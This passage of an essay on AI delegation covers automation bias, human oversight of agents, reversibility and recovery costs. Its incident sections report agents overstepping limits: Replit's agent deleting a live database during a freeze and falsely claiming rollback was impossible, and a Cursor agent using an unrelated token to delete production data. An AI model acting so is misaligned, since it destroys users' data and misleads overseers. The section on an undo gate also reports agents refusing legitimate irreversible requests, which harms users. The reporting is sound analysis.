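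*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on how people perform as automation takes over more of a task. With more automation, people did better in routine operation and had a lower workload, but they were less aware of what was going on and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. A system that only recommends an action is already selecting one, so the problem can begin before anyone has delegated a decision. The experiments predate language models, but people lose track of work they are not doing, whatever kind of machine is doing it.

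AI agents make it harder for a person watching to keep up. According to Anthropic, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, although the typical stretch lasted only about 45 seconds. Anthropic also estimated that when other companies built agents on its models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People were therefore less involved in the tasks that are harder to reconstruct afterwards, probably in part because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

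Slowing a system down can help the person watching it catch errors. Bainbridge suggested that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a pace that the person can follow, even when this is less efficient. The organisation then loses some of the speed it bought the system for.

### Whether the reviewer is willing to overrule

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how much radiologists defer to AI suggestions. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%,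 so even they got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

Training in the use of AI may not be enough protection either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial published in the journal NEJM AI in 2026, involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

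About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. Physicians averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with sound recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Lack of time was probably not the main obstacle to catching the errors, since the physicians had over 12 minutes per case.

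The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course reduced the damage. The course may have helped, but substantial damage remained after it.

In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians were less likely to resist a wrong answer from CORA when they thought the cited passages supported it. Physicians who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they saw no support for CORA's answer in the passages, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a passage supported it. Citations are supposed to help readers check a claim, but a passage about the right disease can seem to support a wrong answer when it doesn't. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may simply have been more plausible.

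A person who agrees with an AI's wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians carried out 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the physicians saw them in only some, chosen at random. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw it and 38.8% of the time if they did not. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounted for at most about 17 percentage points of the agreement, and the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians found the right diagnosis more often with the assistant than without it. One of the researchers' listed affiliations is the company that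 makes the product.

The medical evidence of harm is suggestive but limited. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, concluded that it comes from single or weakly designed studies, which don't establish how large or lasting the effects are. The evidence of benefit in some detection tasks is stronger. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. People can defer to an AI's wrong suggestions even when using it brings a large overall gain.

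Errors were also unusually common in the experiments on deference. In the mammography experiment, a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and in the flawed arm of the NEJM AI trial, half of the recommendations were. If rarer errors are harder to catch, reviewers of a good system may do worse than these participants did.

People can also overrule an AI system too often. Medical Economics reported in 2026 that about 75% of studies on the topic find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. This also happened in Chanda and colleagues' study, where physicians finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions that CORA got right. CORA alone would have made 92 errors, compared with 128 when the physicians made the final choice.

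The expected-cost formula leaves this out, because it assumes that a reviewer never spoils a right decision. Let *f* be the share of right outputs that the reviewer turns into wrong ones. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, human review reduces the number of errors only when:

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

In this study, *d* was about 34% and *f* about 10%. At those rates, giving the physicians the final say reduces errors only if the system is wrong in more than about 24% of cases, but CORA was wrong in 12.5%. As a system improves, a reviewer who once reduced its errors may begin to add to them, even if *d* and *f* stay the same.

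The two kinds of error often differ in how much harm they cause. A reviewer who can only block actions, such as an agent's request to delete a folder, usually causes a delay by wrongly blocking one. A physician who replaces a right diagnosis with a wrong one may cause serious harm. It is therefore easier to justify giving a person a veto than letting them choose the answer.

### Approving every step or stepping in when it matters

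Defenders of human oversight can reply that these failures count against a particular way of organising it. Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires people to be in a position to intervene when it matters, not to approve every action. Its main evidence, described earlier, is that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt more.

The reasons people interrupt Claude give some support to the idea that experienced users supervise it actively. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and many of the rest had nothing to do with errors. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns. If they do so for the same reasons as everyone else, they provide context or a correction in about 3% of turns. This doesn't show that they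 supervise better than people who approve each step.

Anthropic's data on its own staff are similarly incomplete. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Results can therefore improve while people intervene less, but the tool was also improving over this period, so the change in supervision may have contributed nothing.

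The case against step-by-step approval is stronger than the case for any particular replacement. Besides the experiment with planted commands, the evidence includes Anthropic's report that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The 97% proves little by itself, because most commands are safe and deserve approval. The difference between the two rates suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

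Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where actions were approved manually and 2.4% of those where software checked them. Users chose the mode themselves, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even if the mode caused the difference, the result would favour automatic checks over human approval and provide little evidence about human intervention.

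Another option is for people to set rules in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks they had assigned, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven oversteps. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

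The group that set its own rules blocked the fewest oversteps, about 40%, compared with 54% in the group with model screening and 60% in the group asked to approve every action. Only the difference between 40% and 60% remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act, and then they usually said yes. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in this group.

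An approved overstep is not necessarily a mistake, since some participants may have wanted the lounge pass. Yan's design also can't explain why people who had written rules approved more. Participants who reviewed every action spent an average of only 142 seconds on all 18, or about 8 seconds each. Using a model to screen actions, so that participants saw fewer prompts, didn't help. Seven in ten of those prompts concerned an overstep, but participants approved 46% of the oversteps, compared with 40% when they saw every action. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to how much the supervision prevents.

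"Never" rules blocked 31 oversteps, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. No assigned task needed private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any required actions, yet only 10 of 35 participants chose one.

The evidence supports relying on a supervisor to step in when it matters only under fairly narrow conditions. The work should be easy to check, as software often is, and the supervisor should know enough to check it. Errors must stay correctable until the supervisor next looks, which rules out leaving an agent alone for 45 minutes if it can send irreversible payments. Something besides human vigilance should also flag problems, such as an automatic check or the agent itself. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt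 it, but it is unknown whether it stops at the right moments. If an action is quick and irreversible, stepping in comes too late, and only a block or an approval beforehand can prevent the harm.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This makes sense if they see few such requests and care about the result, but even early in their sessions the paid testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. An organisation that relies on a reviewer can measure the catch rate in the same way, by planting harmless test errors and counting how many the reviewer stops. It has to plant only a few, because Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert would make them stop trusting it.

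## Whether the action can be undone

A reviewer who notices an error after an action has taken effect can prevent the harm only if someone can still reverse the action. A reliable way to undo actions therefore gives reviewers more time to catch errors.

No action strictly meets the definition of reversibility, because nobody can restore the previous state in every respect. Sunstein (2010) noted in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time passes. A customer whom a system wrongly locks out for an hour, for example, never gets that hour back. The definition must therefore specify which things have to return to their earlier condition. For an edited document, this might be the text but not the date of the last change.

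People use the word "undo" for three different things. Restoration brings back the earlier state, as when someone replaces a damaged file with a saved copy. Compensation makes up for an action that nobody can reverse. A refund compensates for a wrong charge, although the customer may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime. Deletion only removes the record of an action from one place. If an agent posts an employee's salary in a public channel and deletes the post a minute later, the people who read it still know the salary.

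Compensation may also fall short. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein counts a loss as irreparable if people cannot do enough about it, even if they can do something.

### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three requirements for exact restoration after an agent's action:

1. A complete record of the earlier state exists, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
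2. The responsible party can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log that preserves everything an agent deleted meets the first requirement, but not the second if only an absent administrator can restore the data. If an agent publishes a wrong price and corrects it ten minutes later from a saved copy, the correction meets the first two requirements, but not the third if even one customer has ordered at the wrong price.

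Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements in a scale of five classes, each with a suggested rule for the agent.

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | All three requirements hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
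| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or compensate for it | Never act without authorisation |

An action with several effects gets the class of its least recoverable effect, and an action that the software doesn't recognise goes into R4. The classes apply only when the tool works as requested. They also don't measure harm, so a compensable action can still hurt people badly before anyone compensates them.

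The researchers labelled 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. They put 333 tools (62%) in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are labelled irreversible (R4) and only 15% exactly restorable (R1). These percentages count each tool once, no matter how often agents use it. Anthropic has estimated that only about 0.8% of the actions agents take are irreversible.

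The labels are drafts that the researchers produced with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 ratings this produced, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo. The sample included all 31 tools that the drafts had placed in R1, but the review placed only two tools in that class. A review by one coauthor with AI assistance cannot establish which labels are right. The disagreements were partly about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could carry out the recovery, which often can't be determined from a tool's name or description.

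### Undoing one change without losing another

Restoring an earlier state can itself do damage if other people have made changes since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. They made an edit on the agent's behalf, in some cases added a later edit by a colleague, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The outcome was the same for all four versions of the file.

| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if the file is unchanged since | Merge the versions |
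|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the file | File restored | File restored | File restored |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept |

Restoring the saved copy returned the file to exactly its earlier state every time. A test that checked only for a match with that state would have passed even though the colleague's work was lost.

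The same thing happened in SQLite, a widely used database program. After the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it, deleting the table made the database look as it had before the agent acted, but also erased the colleague's row. Reversing a change to existing data was safer when the researchers saved the old value and restored it only if the agent's value was still there, because this left any later change to that entry in place.

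The usual undo command in Git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code, steps back by one commit, or saved set of changes. When a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, using the command to undo the agent's commit removed the colleague's from the current history instead, although the colleague's file remained on disk. Checking that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

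Reversibility also depended on the browser and the type of text editor. When the researchers closed a tab containing an unsaved plain-text draft, they could recover the draft by reopening the tab in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. They could not recover unsaved rich-text drafts in any of the three browsers.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, using invented data on local machines. The edits were made one at a time, and no outsider could see them. The experiments show several ways an undo can go wrong, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

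### Compensation in databases and agents

Long before AI agents existed, database engineers dealt with actions they could not simply cancel. A database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all, so the system can abandon an unfinished one and leave no changes behind. But a transaction that runs for a long time locks parts of the database, and other users have to wait for them. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of short ones, with other users' work running in between. If the sequence cannot finish, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the changes that have already taken effect.

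Suppose a travel system books a flight and a hotel, then finds that no rental car is available. It cancels the hotel and then the flight. The seat is free again, but the database does not return to its earlier state, because other customers have made bookings in the meantime. One of them may have seen a full flight and travelled with another airline. The design is faster because it lets others see each step as soon as it is complete, but for the same reason it does not meet the third requirement for exact restoration.

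*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies this idea to agents whose users change their minds partway through a task. It sorts actions into those that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file; reversible ones with an exact inverse, such as creating a file; compensable ones, such as booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee; and irreversible ones, such as a settled payment. If a completed action conflicts with the user's new wishes, correcting a compensable one involves some loss, while an irreversible one prevents the agent from fully satisfying those wishes.

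They conclude that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility", however good its planning. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so we learn nothing new from it about how agents behave, but the result is useful for deciding where to direct effort. A better model cannot recall a settled payment, but tool builders can add a cancellation function, and workflow designers can leave irreversible steps until last. For example, an agent that drafts all its emails before sending any gives its user more time to object.

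Zhai and colleagues also conclude that, under their assumptions, an agent whose instructions change should return to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. In experiments with simulated tools, an agent that followed this rule did about as well as one that started from scratch, and it discarded less than a tenth as many completed steps.

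Different definitions can put the same action in different classes. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes it as irreversible because the agent's software cannot restore the earlier state on its own. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an email that delivers content to outsiders belongs in R4. These definitions differ on what counts as an adequate remedy, and the right answer depends on the email. A correction fully repairs a wrong meeting time, but it cannot restore the privacy of a patient whose test results went to a stranger.

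Software can apply the rule in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* without judging what the recipient would accept, but the rule requires the same precautions for trivial emails as for damaging ones. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate software through its screens, keeps the compensable class. Before any rollback, it shows the user which steps the system would restore and which effects it cannot make up for, to prevent a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

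### Knowing what there is to undo

An agent can't reverse or safely repeat an action if it doesn't know whether the action took place. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies a common cause of this uncertainty. An agent asks a payment service to charge a customer, the service does so, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. To the agent, this looks like a failed payment, and if it tries again, the customer may pay twice.

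The researchers ran 12 tasks with and without such a fault, for 2,880 pairs of runs. The agents completed the task in 83.5% of the fault-free runs. Where an agent had shown it could do the task, it succeeded in only 46.7% of the runs with a lost confirmation. Agents that simply retried produced a duplicate action in 53.3% of their trials.

One remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the service can detect a repeat and not carry it out again. On the three tasks where the service supported such keys, every agent able to do the task recovered. Most of the services ignored the keys, so success across all 12 tasks rose only from 42.8% to 53.5%, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Whether a retry is safe therefore depends on the service as well as the agent.

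The main experiment used two small Llama models, far less capable than leading systems, so its exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. Newer commercial models showed the same gap between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze on changes, and then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work.

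According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote on 19 July that Replit's agent had called a rollback impossible and said it had destroyed all versions of the deleted production database, but that "the rollback did work". Fortune also reports that Lemkin got the data back, but describes the recovery as manual.

Lemkin could probably have restored the database all along. The Stack quoted Replit documentation stating that a rollback included "any database changes", and he could run one himself. The risk was that he would believe the agent and stop trying. SaaStr's own account says that the agent's false claim "nearly prevented data recovery" and that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, which may explain the mistake.

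If Lemkin had given up, the data could have been lost permanently. Neon, which supplies databases for Replit apps, says it typically keeps their history for up to seven days. If that limit applied at the time, a user who accepted the agent's answer and looked again two weeks later would have found nothing to restore. An agent's statement about what its user can recover may be wrong, like any other output, and it comes when an error does the most harm. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's answer.

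*Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident database, contains AI-generated text that still refers to "permanent data loss", although the data was recovered.

Replit responded by separating development databases from those used by live apps, improving its rollback system, and giving the agent access to the documentation. The separation helps most because it keeps an agent's experiments away from live data.

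Users can also make the opposite mistake and count on a rollback that doesn't cover what they need. In later documentation, Replit explains that a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, does not automatically restore a live database, and removes every change made after the chosen point. Replit tells users to restore the database and roll back the code separately to return an app and its live data to the same moment. Someone who remembered only that the rollback had worked in 2025 could wrongly expect it to restore everything. The safest way to find out what it covers is to test a restore before giving an agent access.

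### Why irreversibility has a price

Economists worked out how to put a value on irreversibility while studying land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent and its benefits are uncertain. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. Both concluded that waiting may be better even if development looks worthwhile on average, because acting now gives up the chance to use information that arrives later. This holds even for a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average result.

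Suppose an action has a 0.7 chance of gaining 10 and a 0.3 chance of losing 15. Not acting is worth 0. The decision-maker can also give up 1 to wait and learn which outcome would follow.

| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now, with a permanent loss if it goes badly | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 | 2.5 |
| Wait, then act only if the news is good | 0.7 × 10 − 1 | 6 |
| Act now, and undo a bad result for 2 | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 | 6.4 |

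Someone who compared only acting now with never acting would act now, since 2.5 is more than 0, and would miss an option worth more than twice as much. If undoing a bad result lowers the payoff by only 2, acting now becomes the best choice, because waiting lowers the payoff by 1 in every case, whereas undoing lowers it by 2 in three cases out of ten, or 0.6 on average. The two choices would be equally good if undoing a bad result lowered the payoff by about 3.33.

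The loss from irreversibility here is therefore 3.9 for a decision-maker who must act at once or not at all (6.4 − 2.5), but only 0.4 for one who can wait (6.4 − 6). The loss depends heavily on whether the decision can wait, and organisations often adopt AI systems to decide faster.

The calculation for undoing also assumes that someone always notices a bad result in time. Being able to undo an action helps much less when failures are hard to notice. If people notice a bad result with probability *d* and otherwise suffer the full loss of 15, acting now beats waiting only when *d* is above about 90%.

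Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. Let *A* be the value of acting and *N* the value of not acting, both uncertain at the start. The value of learning before the choice is:

average of max(*A*, *N*) − max(average of *A*, average of *N*)

In the example, the first term is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 and the second is 2.5, so learning first is worth 4.5. Waiting reduces this by 1, which leaves the decision-maker 3.5 better off. Without that reduction, the difference is never negative, because someone who has learned the outcome can still make the choice they would have made without learning it.

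Fisher stresses that this value requires both new information and the freedom to postpone. Waiting gains nothing if no new information will arrive. If the action could be undone without loss, acting now would be worth 7 in the example, and there would be no reason to delay. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* similarly concludes that uncertainty does not affect the timing of a fully reversible business investment.

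Irreversibility may also matter less than other uncertainties. *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on environmental policy, describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. This kind of calculation works even less well when a loss is unique. Sunstein separates losses that people can weigh against the gains from those that can't be measured on the same scale, such as the extinction of a species.

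Counting irreversibility against an action is also different from forbidding the action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate that blocks an agent's action unless it can find a good enough way to undo it. In tests of six models in three simulated customer-service settings, the gate improved average task scores in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the score of a small Llama model rose from 0.29 to 0.47, but that of the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. Five of the six models did worse in the retail setting. The scores don't measure harm prevented, so they may understate the gate's benefits. Still, customers often want actions that can't be fully undone, and a capable agent that refuses such requests fails at its job.

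### When waiting is irreversible too

Waiting can be less reversible than acting, because some options may disappear in the meantime. This is often true when a doctor suspects a serious bacterial infection. If the doctor waits for a laboratory result before prescribing an antibiotic, the infection may cause permanent damage. A patient who starts an unnecessary antibiotic can usually stop taking it, although any side effects that have already occurred may remain.

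The worked example can include this by letting the gain shrink during the delay. If it falls from 10 to 5, waiting is worth 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5, the same as acting at once with no undo. If it falls further, the decision-maker should act now even though a bad result would be permanent. The OECD chapter makes the same point about climate policy. Governments may be unable to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but they may also be unable to reverse the warming that occurs while they wait for better science. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that delay can reduce benefits gradually or eliminate the opportunity altogether.

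A rule that sends every irreversible action to a person can do harm, because the situation may get worse while the request waits. A bank's fraud system, for example, may have seconds to decide about a suspicious payment. Letting the payment through may be final, whereas staff can lift a hold the next morning. The hold is usually the better default, but not if the payment is for urgent surgery. Whoever sets the rule has to consider what each option, including doing nothing, would make impossible.

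Sometimes an organisation can take a smaller step that leaves it free to go ahead or turn back later. It can suspend an account instead of deleting it, or release an update to a few users before releasing it to everyone. These steps also produce information, which a delay may not.

### When reversible steps add up

A sequence of actions can be irreversible even if each action was reversible when the agent took it. Suppose a document system keeps the last 20 versions of a file and an agent makes 30 small edits. After each edit, someone could have restored the previous version, but by the end the system no longer has the original.

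One step can also remove the safeguard that makes a later step reversible. An agent might cut the time a company keeps backups from 30 days to one, a setting that anyone can change back. It might then make a wrong edit to the customer database, which staff could undo from the previous day's backup. If they don't notice for three days, the backups from before the edit will have been deleted, and changing the setting back will not recover them.

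Even two actions that change nothing can together disclose private data. An agent may read a private file and then request a web page, and the request can send part of the file to whoever runs the site. Once an agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software classifies any later call that could send data out as R4, unless every destination is on an approved list.

Scoring steps one at a time can easily miss such effects. Kang and colleagues score a sequence by its least reversible step, which works well when a single payment makes an otherwise harmless plan irreversible. But if every step has a perfect score, so does the sequence, and only a separate check for conflicts between the steps could reveal the problem.

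Long tasks are difficult to undo even when their steps do not interact. If each undo works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of fully reversing 50 steps is only about 61%. Saving the whole state before the agent starts allows a single restore to replace the 50 separate undos. However, that restore also removes whatever other people did while the agent was working, as happened with the colleague's erased paragraph. For a long task in a shared system, the agent can work on a separate copy, and someone can compare it with the live version before merging the two. A copy cannot contain the effects of emails and payments, so these need a different precaution, such as holding them in a queue until the comparison is complete.

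## What it costs to put a wrong decision right

Even when an action can be undone, someone has to discover what needs undoing, do the work and deal with whatever happened in the meantime. Recovery can therefore be ruinous even when the action is reversible. A carmaker whose system approved a faulty brake part can replace the part in every car it sold, but may go bankrupt doing so. An irreversible action can also be easy to put right. An email with the wrong meeting time can't be unsent once people have read it, but a second email can correct it.

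### The parts of the cost and who pays them

| Part of the cost | What someone has to do | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Recognise the error and report it | The organisation if it monitors the system, otherwise the customer who complains |
| Stopping | Halt the system and do its work another way | The organisation, and customers who have to wait |
| Finding everything affected | Search the records for other decisions with the same fault | The organisation if it searches, otherwise the people it never finds |
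| Restoring | Undo each wrong decision | The organisation or its suppliers, and customers who must supply documents |
| Compensating | Make up for losses that remain | Whoever is liable, or the people harmed if nobody pays |

The expected-cost formula includes all of these, but an organisation that fills it in from its own accounts will count only its own costs. Suppose correcting one of System B's errors costs the company 10, as before, and also costs the customer 90 in lost time and fees. *R* is then really 100, so System B's cost per decision is 14.50 instead of 5.95. If the same is true of System A, its cost rises only from 16.04 to 16.40, because people rarely catch its errors in time to repair them. System B's advantage shrinks from 10.09 to 1.90 per decision, but the company's accounts would not show this.

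### How delay adds to the cost

Suppose an agent starts issuing 50 wrong refunds an hour, day and night, each for £40. Staff need 15 minutes per customer to ask for the money back.

| Agent stopped after | Wrong refunds | Money paid out | Staff time to ask for it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | about 8 | about £330 | 2 hours |
| 1 hour | 50 | £2,000 | 12.5 hours |
| 1 day | 1,200 | £48,000 | 300 hours |
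| 3 days | 3,600 | £144,000 | 900 hours |

The cost per refund is the same in every row, and the total grows only because the agent keeps making the same error. If staff time costs £24 an hour, asking a customer to return the money costs £6, so it is worthwhile only if more than 15% of customers do. The company may well write off the loss instead.

The hourly loss can also grow the longer an error continues. If customers tell one another about the refunds and the number doubles each day, three days cost £336,000. A limit of £1,000 a day on refunds without staff approval would hold the three-day loss to £3,000. Such a limit is useful where errors are hard to notice, because it works even if nobody spots them.

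### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored alongside it. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

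The agent had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It looked for another one, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it also allowed deletions.

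Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the most recent backup that PocketOS could use was three months old. Restoring it got the rental firms working again, but they were missing three months of bookings and all recent customer accounts. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

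Crane reached the chief executive on Sunday, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full". Railway had kept disaster backups at another site, but its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the deletion made them look unavailable in its interface. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to reverse such a deletion, but the agent had used an older route that deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

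Noticing the error took minutes and restoring the data took half an hour. Most of the disruption came from the two days in between, when nobody dealing with the problem had confirmed that a usable copy existed. A supplier's written commitment on what it can recover, and how fast, might have shortened that gap, though better monitoring of the agent would not have. Crane's post asked for such a commitment.

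The rental firms bore much of the burden of the recovery, although they had chosen neither Cursor nor Railway. Before all the data was recovered, Crane expected to spend weeks sorting out billing, because newer customers were still in the payment system but not in the restored database. The full recovery probably removed most of that work, but it may have added some, since bookings entered over the weekend had to be combined with the recovered records.

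If no copy exists, recovery means doing the work again. In October 2026, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) described the loss of a finished season and months of work.

### Michigan's fraud findings

PocketOS could see immediately that something was wrong, and it had a strong reason to fix it. Recovery is slower when the errors hurt people outside the organisation, as happened with two well-documented government systems in Michigan and Australia. Michigan's software compared records to find discrepancies, and Australia's did simple arithmetic on tax data, so neither was AI in the modern sense. But both meet the definition of delegation, because their findings took effect unless the person concerned objected.

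Michigan's MiDAS system checked the records of people who had received unemployment benefits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, its developers designed it to decide automatically whether someone had committed fraud and then collect the money, including by intercepting tax refunds and taking part of people's wages.

The state later reviewed 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 of the cases, and the review reversed 85% of those findings. The computer had flagged the other 22,589 cases and referred them to investigators, and the review reversed 44% of these. In total, about 44,000 findings, or 70%, were wrong. An often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from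 an earlier, smaller review that found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported.

According to the state, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The accusation was still a costly error, because a finding of fraud brought penalties as well as repayment.

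The accused had to notice the error themselves, and they had little time to do so. According to a federal appeals court opinion published by FindLaw, a finding became final unless the agency received a protest within 30 days. The state took the plaintiffs' money months or years later, by refusing new benefits, intercepting tax refunds or garnishing wages. Anyone who had overlooked or misunderstood the agency's letter would therefore have felt the first effects of the error well after the deadline for contesting it.

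By then the damage could be much larger than the original sum. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) describes people who lost homes to foreclosure, had vehicles repossessed or went bankrupt, and some who still failed credit checks years later. A refund does not reverse a foreclosure, so recovery required more than returning the money.

After its review, the state began refunding more than $20.8 million. Compensation took longer, and claimants sued in 2015, according to the State of Michigan's *Wrongful Unemployment Class Action Settlement Deadlines Approach in Early April* (2023). According to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), the parties announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024. By then, more than ten years had passed since the earliest findings.

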